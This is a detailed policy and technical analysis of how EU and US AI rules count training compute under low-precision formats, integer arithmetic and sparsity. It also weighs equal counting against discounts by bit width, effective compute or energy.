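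Integer arithmetic is more likely to matter when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another. The Commission counts the forward passes that produce such data, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. These clearly count if the model runs in FP8, but a developer could argue that most of them don't if it runs in INT8.

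### Equal counting and the 30% margin

Under paragraph 125 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers count every operation equally, regardless of floating-point precision. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore over the threshold even if all of them are in FP4, although bit-weighted counting would put it at 3 × 10²⁴.

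Developers can choose how to estimate the total, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 10²⁵ operations, the true total has to lie between 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. The reported figure can therefore exceed the true total by a factor of at most 1.43 or fall short of it by a factor of at most 1.3, so a twofold precision error is too large in either direction.

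The margin can cover smaller mistakes with mixed formats. Suppose a developer knows a run's utilisation relative to its blended peak, but multiplies it by the peak of the shorter format. If a share f of the operations uses the shorter format, and its peak is r times the BF16 peak, then

overestimate = f + r × (1 − f)

| Chip and short format | r | Overestimate if f is 85% | Smallest f within the margin |
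|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 2 | 1.15 | 58% |
| B200, FP4 | 4 | 1.45 | 86% |
| B300, FP4 | 6 | 1.75 | 92% |
| Rubin, FP4 | 8.75 | 2.16 | 95% |

On an H100, the developer can ignore the BF16 operations in most FP8 runs and still meet the accuracy standard, but on a Rubin, ignoring them would make the estimate too high even if they were only 10% of operations.

The margin also matters close to the threshold. If a run actually took 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ would be within the margin and would put the model below the threshold. The developer would still have to believe that estimate and document its assumptions and uncertainties.

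### What changed from the draft

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025) already included the rule of equal counting, but it was stricter about errors and more specific about number formats.

| | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | all operations equal | all operations equal |
| Accepted error | approximations that change the result by less than 5% | 30% of the reported estimate |
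| Peak for mixed formats | weighted average | no rule |
| Parameters in the formula | those active in each forward pass | all of them, for some dense models |

Under the draft, developers would take a weighted average of peak rates if they used different chips, or the same chips with different number formats. The draft didn't specify the weights, and weighting by share of operations gives the wrong answer. The final guidelines weight the average by the number of chips of each type and leave out number formats.

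Developers can still count the compute of some mixed-precision runs under the final text. When the number of chips changes during training, they can apply the hardware formula to each period and add the results. The same method works for a run that starts in NVFP4 and finishes in BF16, as Dory's did. It doesn't work when a run alternates between formats within every training step, as most FP8 and FP4 runs do with BF16.

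The missing rule affects one of the Commission's own examples. Model B is an image generator with 1 billion parameters, trained for 200,000 hours on A100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gives about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. That is just above the 10²³ level at which the Commission's criterion treats a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose. As with Model H, the guidelines don't name a format, but the assumed peak is close to the A100's dense BF16 rate. In TF32, the A100's dense peak is 156 trillion, and the same hours and utilisation would give 5.6 × 10²² operations, which is below that level.

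The change to the parameter formula could cause confusion about mixture-of-experts models. The Commission restricts the formula to dense models and otherwise asks for the number of operations performed. If someone mistakenly applied the final version to all of Nemotron 3 Ultra's parameters, instead of the tenth that are active, its pretraining would appear to be well over the EU threshold when it is below it.

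### "Integer or floating-point operations"

American rules mostly avoid the EU's problem with integers by counting both integer and floating-point operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold and wording in SB 53, its law on frontier models.

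New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

None of these phrases weights operations by precision, so the natural reading is that operations count equally at any precision. The phrases also don't specify whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two. "Integer operations" is also very broad, because it includes the arithmetic a computer does to work out memory addresses and count the steps in a loop, which nobody includes in training compute.

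The choice between these phrases could matter for networks with 1-bit weights and activations, which a chip can run with simple logic instead of multiplication. Such logic might not count as integer arithmetic, but it would very likely count as a computational operation.

South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act also sets a threshold of 10²⁶, but in floating-point operations. As with the EU definition, it is therefore unclear whether integer operations count.

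### Sparsity in a threshold for clusters

The clearest American wording on sparsity applies to hardware. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed quarterly reports from developers of large models and owners of large computing clusters. Under the thresholds quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), a training run would count if it used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A cluster would count if its chips were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second and it could theoretically exceed 10²⁰ operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity".

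The last two words rule out the sparse peak, but the proposal's threshold doesn't specify a number format. The table shows roughly how many chips it takes to reach 10²⁰ operations per second.

| Chip | BF16, dense | Fastest format, dense | Fastest format, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | 25,300 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 2,860 | 2,000 |

Because the threshold refers to a theoretical maximum, the middle column is probably right. A company could perhaps have argued in 2024 that FP4 wasn't a format "for AI training", but NVIDIA has since trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in NVFP4. If the middle column is right, a company with a cluster of about 2,900 Rubins would have had to report it, even though the cluster can do only a ninth of the threshold rate in BF16. The Bureau hadn't adopted the proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

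### The control on model weights

The most detailed American definition of training compute was in entry 4E091, the control on model weights in the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted "mathematical operations", a term that covers integer as well as floating-point operations, in pretraining and later training. In a technical note, it derived the usual formula, 6 × parameters × data points, for a single-layer network, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Exporters had to count operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", so the number format did not affect the count.

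The same phrase makes the treatment of sparsity uncertain. When a chip skips half the multiplications in a layer, it is arguably implementing the same layer in a different way, so the skipped multiplications would count. But the formula starts from parameters learned in training. If pruning holds half of a layer's weights at zero throughout training, a developer could argue that those weights were never learned and that the layer's parameter count should be halved.

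### Guidance from developers and researchers

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, recommends counting floating-point and integer operations equally, whatever their precision. The Forum argues that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the total number of operations, though it acknowledges that the underlying workload can depend on precision. It would also accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, the same figure as in the EU's April draft.

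For a first assessment, the Forum suggests a much less exact method, in which a developer can multiply chip-days by the chip's peak rate. It doesn't mention utilisation. For DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million chip-hours, this gives 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations with the BF16 peak and 1.9 × 10²⁵ with the FP8 peak. Only the FP8 figure exceeds the EU threshold, and the parameter formula gives just 3.3 × 10²⁴. The method is safe enough for finding models that need a closer look, because it errs on the high side if the developer uses the peak for the fastest format in the run.

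*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises the Forum's guidance for other reasons, such as leaving out discarded versions of a model. None of the paper's seven headline principles is about number formats.

In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues also recommend counting operations equally regardless of precision. They argue that an FP32 model performs only marginally better than an FP16 model trained with the same number of operations. For hardware-based estimates, they recommend that developers use the chip's peak throughput for the number format in the run, and update it whenever the format changes. They accept that using the shortest format's peak on shared chips overestimates compute, because the threshold is meant to catch risky models. The Commission hasn't adopted all of their advice.

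Their treatment of BitNet contradicts counting all operations equally regardless of precision. They estimate that, on 7-nanometre chips, a multiplication and an addition in FP16 use 7.66 picojoules, while the BitNet equivalent uses 0.20. Dividing the usual factor of 6 by the ratio of these energies, 38.3, gives their suggested formula for training compute, 0.16 × parameters × tokens.

But that ratio measures energy, not operations. Weights that are only −1 or 1 remove the need to multiply in the forward pass and in one of the two backward matrix multiplications. The other backward matrix multiplication computes the gradients of the weights without using the weights themselves, so it isn't affected. The factor would fall from 6 to about 4 on hardware designed for such a network, but it would stay at 6 on ordinary chips, which do the multiplications anyway.

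For a network with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the three factors give very different totals:

| Method | Factor | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on ordinary chips | 6 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations on specialised chips | 4 | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Energy, as Erben and colleagues suggest | 0.16 | 3.2 × 10²³ |

Only the first total exceeds the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues also advise developers to calculate the operations a network actually performs, which supports one of the first two rows.

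### How the rules compare

Erben and colleagues give the most direct advice on 2:4 sparsity. They recommend counting only operations on non-zero weights. The Commission's phrase "operations performed" suggests the same approach, but its guidelines never mention pruned weights.

| Rule or guidance | Precision | Integers | Sparsity | Silent on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | no weights | outside the literal definition | no rule | skipped operations |
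| EU guidelines | all equal | probably included | operations performed | peak for mixed formats |
| Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 | no weights | included | no rule | multiply-accumulates |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | no weights | included | no rule | multiply-accumulates |
| US reporting proposal, 2024 | no weights | included | dense peak for clusters | format of the peak |
| 4E091 | no weights | included | unclear | pruned weights |
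| Frontier Model Forum | all equal | included | no rule | utilisation |
| Erben and colleagues | all equal, except BitNet | not discussed | non-zero weights only | integer formats |

To see how far apart these rules can be, suppose a training run would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations if the chips skipped nothing. Pruning lets them skip a quarter, and 90% of the operations they do perform are in INT8. (No large run is known to have combined the two.)

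| What counts | Total | Threshold of 10²⁵ | Threshold of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations, including skipped ones | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | over | over |
| Operations performed | 9 × 10²⁵ | over | under |
| Floating-point operations performed | 9 × 10²⁴ | under | under |

A developer could defend the first total under 4E091, the second under the Commission's guidelines, and the third under the literal definition in the AI Act.

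## Should low-precision operations count for less toward an AI threshold?

If a law counts every operation equally, a developer can cross its threshold just by switching to shorter numbers, with the same chips and the same training time. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 B200s for 90 days at 35% utilisation. In BF16, each chip has a dense peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, so the run performs

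10,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 2,250 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 6.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The B200's peak is twice as high in FP8 as in 16-bit formats, and four times as high in FP4. At 35% of those peaks, the same chips would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in FP8 or 2.4 × 10²⁶ in FP4. Both totals exceed the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

| Method of counting | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
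| Effective compute | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Bit-weighted | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 × 10²⁵ |

Two of the three runs exceed the threshold if all operations count equally, and none do if operations are weighted by bit width. The effective-compute row assumes that an FP4 operation is worth 0.6 of a 16-bit one, as results from the better training methods suggest, and that an FP8 operation is worth 0.83, based on Kumar and colleagues' formula. With these values, the FP8 run is too close to the threshold to call. The FP4 run exceeds the threshold as long as an FP4 operation is worth at least 0.41 of a 16-bit one.

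### How the result depends on utilisation

The totals in the table increase with utilisation. If operations at every precision count equally, the run reaches 10²⁶ operations at 57% utilisation in BF16, 29% in FP8 and 14% in FP4.

| Utilisation | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 35% | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

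Assuming the same utilisation in every format is unrealistic, because lower precision raises training speed by much less than it raises peak throughput. In NVIDIA's tests on B200s, MXFP8 was 1.28 to 1.37 times as fast as BF16, and NVFP4 was 1.59 times as fast. If the BF16 run reaches 35% of its peak, the MXFP8 and NVFP4 runs reach a much smaller percentage of theirs.

| | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
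| Utilisation of the format's own peak | 35% | 22–24% | 14% |
| Equal counting | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8–8.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Effective compute | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.5–7.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Bit-weighted counting | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9–4.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

Now no run crosses the threshold under any method. The three runs have nearly the same effective compute, but equal counting makes the FP4 run look 1.6 times as large as the BF16 run, and bit-weighted counting makes it look 0.4 times as large. Very large models probably gain more speed from FP4 than NVIDIA's test models did, so a real frontier run would fall between the two sets of figures.

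### Arguments for equal counting

Erben and colleagues defend equal counting by arguing that models trained with the same number of operations have nearly the same capabilities at any precision. They cite no experiment for this, and they list no format with lower precision than FP8. At 4 bits, the claim holds only if the difference is measured in loss rather than compute. For an example run, the constants from Castro and colleagues gave a gap in loss of only 1.7%, but that gap corresponded to 40% of the run's compute.

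An error of 40% may be tolerable in a threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that the exact method of measuring compute isn't critical while the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. Heim is also one of Erben's co-authors. At that pace, a factor of 0.6 equals four to five months of growth. Counting each FP4 operation as a quarter of an operation would give developers another year of growth before they reach the threshold.

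The two simple rules can also be compared by how far each is from effective compute. If an FP4 operation is worth 0.6, equal counting overstates a run by a factor of 1.7, and bit-weighting understates it by a factor of 2.4. In general, equal counting has the smaller error, as a ratio, whenever

worth of an operation > √(bit length / 16)

The break-even value is 0.5 for FP4 and 0.71 for FP8. The best estimate for each format is above its break-even value, though not far above for FP4.

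If all operations count equally, a developer can estimate training compute by multiplying active parameters by tokens by six, without knowing which layers used FP4. Heim and Koessler favour training compute as a measure partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A bit-weighted estimate would also require the share of operations in each format, which the developer may not know until it learns which layers must stay in BF16.

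Bit-weighting can be the simpler method when compute is estimated from the chips used. A cloud provider may know that a customer used 10,000 B200s for 90 days without knowing the number format. At 100% utilisation, the bit-weighted total can't exceed 1.7 × 10²⁶ in any format. With equal counting, the limit ranges from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 7.0 × 10²⁶, depending on the format. This matters because Heim and Koessler want cloud providers to help verify developers' figures, and Erben and colleagues mainly recommend measuring compute from hardware. But the advantage disappears on Rubin, where peak throughput doesn't double each time the number of bits is halved.

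Equal counting also avoids rewarding developers for switching to a lower-precision format. To match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in BF16, a developer using FP4 needs about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which bit-weighting reduces to 4.2 × 10²⁵. The developer could run 4 × 10²⁶ FP4 operations, equivalent to 2.4 × 10²⁶ in BF16, before its weighted total reached the 10²⁶ threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer that cuts its compute also cuts its model's capabilities. A discount based on bits would weaken that argument, because for the same number of operations, switching to FP4 would cut the counted compute by 75% but the effective compute by only 40%.

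A defender of discounts can reply that equal counting also creates a distortion. The cluster would perform 7.0 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16 at 40% utilisation. A competitor with the same chips would perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in FP4 at NVIDIA's measured speed, equivalent to about 6.7 × 10²⁵ in BF16. Only the competitor would cross the threshold, although its model would be slightly less capable.

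How much this matters depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. Heim and Koessler see thresholds as a first filter and think regulators should then look at the model itself. In the EU, a developer over the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. If equal counting wrongly puts a model over the threshold, the developer has to do extra work, but if a discount keeps a dangerous model under it, that model might never be examined. That favours equal counting as long as the extra work stays modest.

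### Arguments for a discount

Governments could use one method for chips and models if the rules for both weighted operations by bit length, as US export controls do with Total Processing Performance (TPP). The cluster of 10,000 B200s has a total TPP of 360 million. Dividing by 16 gives 2.25 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying that by training time and utilisation gives the bit-weighted size of the run. An official could then work out how long a data centre would need to train a model above the threshold.

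TPP and training thresholds have different purposes. TPP rates a chip before anyone knows what it will run, so officials use the format that gives the highest score. A training threshold uses the number of operations in a finished run as a rough sign of what the resulting model can do. Converting TPP into an estimate of a run's operations also works badly on newer chips. A Rubin chip's TPP comes from its 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so the estimate for a BF16 run would be more than double the actual count.

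A second reason for a discount is cost. All three runs in the example use 21.6 million chip-hours, so it seems odd to regulate only the ones that use shorter numbers. Heim and Koessler list the link between compute and cost as an advantage of thresholds, because it keeps the burden on companies with large budgets. They estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour.

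Those figures show how much the link between operations and cost depends on precision. They imply 714 trillion operations per second from each chip, which is 36% of the H100's FP8 peak but 72% of its BF16 peak. Few BF16 training runs come close to 72%. At 40% of the BF16 peak, the same number of operations would cost about $126 million. With the speed-ups that NVIDIA measured for FP8 on H100s, the cost would be $83 million to $102 million. A threshold of 10²⁶ unweighted operations therefore covers training runs with smaller budgets as number formats get shorter.

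Bit-weighting would overcorrect for this, because an FP4 operation takes far more than a quarter of the chip time of a BF16 one in practice. On Rubin, bit-weighting wouldn't even give equal totals at equal utilisation. Suppose 5,000 Rubins run for 90 days at 35% of their peak in each format:

| Format | Equal counting | Bit-weighted counting |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| FP8 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
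| FP4 | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

Here a company would still cross the threshold by switching from BF16 to FP8, despite the discount.

A regulator who cares about cost can measure it directly, and a threshold in dollars needs no weights for number formats. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that a developer can't avoid both by shifting resources from one to the other. They don't discuss number formats, and they call compute "unambiguous" because different devices can use different amounts of power for the same computations. That is true if the devices also use the same formats, but in the example, identical devices running for the same time give three different totals.

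The third argument for a discount is that models lose capabilities when their numbers have too few bits. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk, argues that applying one threshold to integer and floating-point operations makes no sense because low precision usually hurts performance significantly. If so, a low-precision model would pose less risk than a full-precision model with the same number of operations.

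Her argument partly confuses models trained in low precision with models rounded to it afterwards. Developers train many quantised models at 16 bits and round them only later, so no discount would apply. Among methods that train in 4 bits, the older ones that Castro and colleagues tested had efficiency factors below 0.1, so a large discount would have been reasonable for them. But a company is unlikely to spend tens of millions of dollars on a method that wastes more than 90% of its operations. The factors that matter for a threshold are those of methods good enough for a frontier run, and the best estimate for those at 4 bits is about 0.6.

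Hooker's argument is stronger below 4 bits. Panferov and colleagues found capacities of about 0.1 or less in extreme 2-bit cases, close to the 0.125 that bit-weighting would give. If someone trained a frontier model that way, counting all operations equally could exaggerate its effective compute tenfold. No known large training run has done this.

### Other differences between operations

A discount for precision would correct for only one of the reasons some operations improve a model more than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o and concludes that an operation improves a model far more in reasoning training than in further pretraining. If OpenAI had put the same extra compute into pretraining GPT-4o, the gains would have been negligible. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth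 5 to 20 times as much training compute. The difference between 0.6 and 1 is small by comparison.

This makes an exact discount for low-precision operations less valuable, though regulators may still have reason to account for precision, because a small error can be worth fixing if the fix is easy. A regulator could adjust an FP4 run from 2.4 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and still know little about the model if a tenth of the run was reinforcement learning.

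Bit-weighting could even make comparisons between stages of training worse. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10¹¹ to learn from that move, according to Erben and colleagues. More than 99% of the compute therefore went into generating training data. If a similar system generated its moves in FP4 and did its learning in BF16, bit-weighting would cut its total by almost three quarters. That cut would be justified only if FP4 made the moves much less useful for training, and a scaling law for text can't show whether it would.

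### A discount based on energy

Erben and colleagues make an exception for BitNet. They estimate that it uses 38.3 times less energy than FP16, so they cut the usual factor of 6 in the training formula to 0.16.

With this discount, a developer would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ counted operations only after training that takes about 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations on ordinary chips. The 10,000 B200s in the example would need 15 years to perform that many operations in BF16 at 35% utilisation. A company could train a BitNet model with far more compute than the rest of the industry uses and stay below the threshold.

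Energy is a poor guide to what a model has learned. If a company trains a model on chips from a better manufacturing process, it uses less energy but gets the same model. Erben and colleagues give a range of 8.8 to 38.8 for BitNet's energy savings. Dividing 6 by each end gives factors of 0.68 and 0.15, so the choice of comparison could change a total more than fourfold.

The energy method that Erben and colleagues use for BitNet also conflicts with their rule for other formats. In most of the hardware designs discussed earlier, halving the bits roughly halved the energy. If they applied the method to FP8 and FP4, the factor would therefore fall from 6 to about 3 for FP8 and 1.5 for FP4. This would weight operations by bit width, which their annex rejects.

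The calculation also has two smaller problems. Erben and colleagues derive 0.16 from the formula for training, but a footnote describes the result as an estimate of BitNet's *inference* compute. Their energy figures also seem to be in the wrong unit. They give 7.66 picojoules for an FP16 multiplication and addition, but at about 0.15 picojoules per operation, the two should take around 0.3 picojoules. Since the figures are for a model with 30 billion parameters, they are probably totals for running the whole model, in joules. The ratio of 38.3 would be the same in either unit.

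The discount contradicts Erben and colleagues' own advice to count the operations a network performs, which would give a factor of 4 to 6. They also suggest dividing the number of parameters by 38 to get "effective" parameters. Kumar and colleagues use a similar term for the share of parameters that remains useful after rounding, which they measure from the loss of trained models. The 38 is based only on energy, so it doesn't measure how many parameters are useful.

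### Arithmetic that is hard to count

A stricter count of "operations performed" also has problems, because the total then depends on the chip's circuits. For example, a model with ternary weights might normally take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, with a third of its weights equal to zero at any given time.

| Hardware | Operations per parameter and token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips that multiply by every weight | 6 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
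| Chips that add or subtract instead of multiplying by a weight | 4 | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |
| The same chips, skipping weights that are zero | 3.3 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ |

The model is identical in all three cases, but only the first total is above 10²⁶. The third total is no lower because computing the weight gradients still takes ordinary multiplications.

Other chips could replace multiplication with addition even when the weights aren't ternary. Take two numbers written as 1 + a and 1 + b, where a and b are the fractions that the mantissas store. Their product is

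(1 + a) × (1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

When a and b are small fractions, a chip can approximate (1 + a) × (1 + b) as 1 + a + b, leaving out the ab term. For 1.25 × 1.5, this gives 1.75 instead of 1.875, an error of about 7%. Multiplying floating-point numbers already involves adding their exponents, so a single integer addition can handle both the exponents and the fractions. A multiply-accumulate then consists of one integer addition and one floating-point addition. Under an American law that counts both integer and floating-point operations, this would still be two operations, but under a literal reading of the EU's definition it would be one. It isn't clear that a frontier model could train well with errors of this size, so for now the problem is with how the laws are worded, not with enforcing them.

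A threshold set in floating-point operations also misses training done entirely in integers, but a simple change of wording would fix this. Heim and Koessler recommend that the EU set its threshold in "operations" instead, which would cover future kinds of arithmetic and match the American wording.

To deal with ternary weights as well, a regulator could count the multiply-accumulates in the mathematical description of the model, regardless of which circuits perform them. All three rows would then total 1.2 × 10²⁶. The rescinded US control on model weights came close to this by requiring exporters to ignore the implementation.

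The drawback of counting a model's operations regardless of the hardware is that the total includes work a chip skips. Casper and colleagues would count multiplications by zero that the hardware carries out, because they think developers should report the compute they actually use. By that rule, a chip that skips zeros gives a lower total than one that multiplies by them. Regulators have to choose between counting the model's operations and counting the hardware's, and counting the model's is more suitable for a threshold about capabilities.

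### Possible remedies

A regulator who wants some discount for low precision could limit its size. For example, an operation might count in proportion to its bits, but never as less than half an operation. No published proposal seems to include a floor like this in a training threshold, but the formula the US used for computers before 2006, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), had one at a third of a 64-bit operation. CTP's weights, relative to a 16-bit operation, were 0.83 at 8 bits and 0.75 at 4 bits.

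| Rule | FP8 run | FP4 run |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| CTP's weights, relative to 16 bits | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Effective compute | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Bit-weighted, but never below one half | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Bit-weighted | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 × 10²⁵ |

A formula that officials wrote for scientific computers happens to come closer to effective compute than today's formula for AI chips. But at 1 bit it would still count an operation as 0.69 of a 16-bit one, which is almost certainly too much. A floor of one half works less well at 8 and 4 bits, because it treats FP8 and FP4 alike and puts the FP8 run well below the threshold even though the run's effective compute is about 10²⁶.

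Using effective compute would be more accurate in principle. Heim and Koessler agree that it is a better proxy for risk than a plain count, but point out that it is much harder to measure, and a first filter has to be easy to apply early in a model's development. A developer would need to train comparison models before the main run and then assume that the results hold at a much larger scale. It would also have a reason to choose a comparison that undervalues low-precision operations. In the example, claiming that an FP4 operation is worth 0.4 instead of 0.6 would bring the run under 10²⁶, and a regulator would have trouble proving the claim wrong.

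A regulator could avoid that dispute by publishing a standard factor for each format, but would have to revise the factors regularly. Better training methods are narrowing the gap in loss between NVFP4 and BF16, so a discount that is right today will soon be too large. Counting all operations equally would need no revision and would become more accurate as the gap closes.

The European Commission says it will review its guidelines when technology or practical experience makes that necessary, and the AI Act already lets the Commission change the threshold itself. Casper and colleagues suggest updating standards every three or six months. That may be too often for rules on number formats, since a training run can last several months and a developer needs to know at the start how its operations will count. A regulator could solve this by applying the rules in force when the run began.

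Cheaper operations could also be a reason to raise the threshold for everyone. Heim and Koessler make this argument about compute in general, because a fixed threshold covers smaller companies as prices fall. They add that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since developers can train more capable models with less compute. Changing the threshold adjusts for both trends without favoring any number format.

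Some researchers would tie the threshold to the leading models instead. Hooker suggests giving extra scrutiny to roughly the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked by several measures rather than by compute alone. Erben and colleagues want thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If all developers switched from BF16 to FP4 together, a ranking by compute would stay the same even though every total rose. But while only some had switched, the ranking would depend on how operations were counted. If all operations count equally, an FP4 run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations ranks above a BF16 run of 10²⁶, but by effective compute the FP4 run is slightly smaller, at 9 × 10²⁵.

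The cheapest remedy is to keep equal counting and have developers report their operations by format. Casper and colleagues already call for itemised reports that auditors can check, although their items are activities such as generating data, not number formats. If the developer in the example kept 15% of its operations in BF16 and still reached 35% of the blended peak, it would report:

| Format | Operations |
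|---|---|
| FP4 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| BF16 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

The total determines whether the model is over the threshold, and a regulator can later apply any weights to the FP4 and BF16 counts. If the report also gives the type of chip and the number of chip-hours, the regulator can check whether the counts are plausible. At full speed, a B200 would need 16 billion seconds for the FP4 operations and 11 billion for the BF16 ones, which together are 35% of the 78 billion chip-seconds in the run. A figure above 100% would be impossible, and one above about 60% would be a reason to ask for the training logs.
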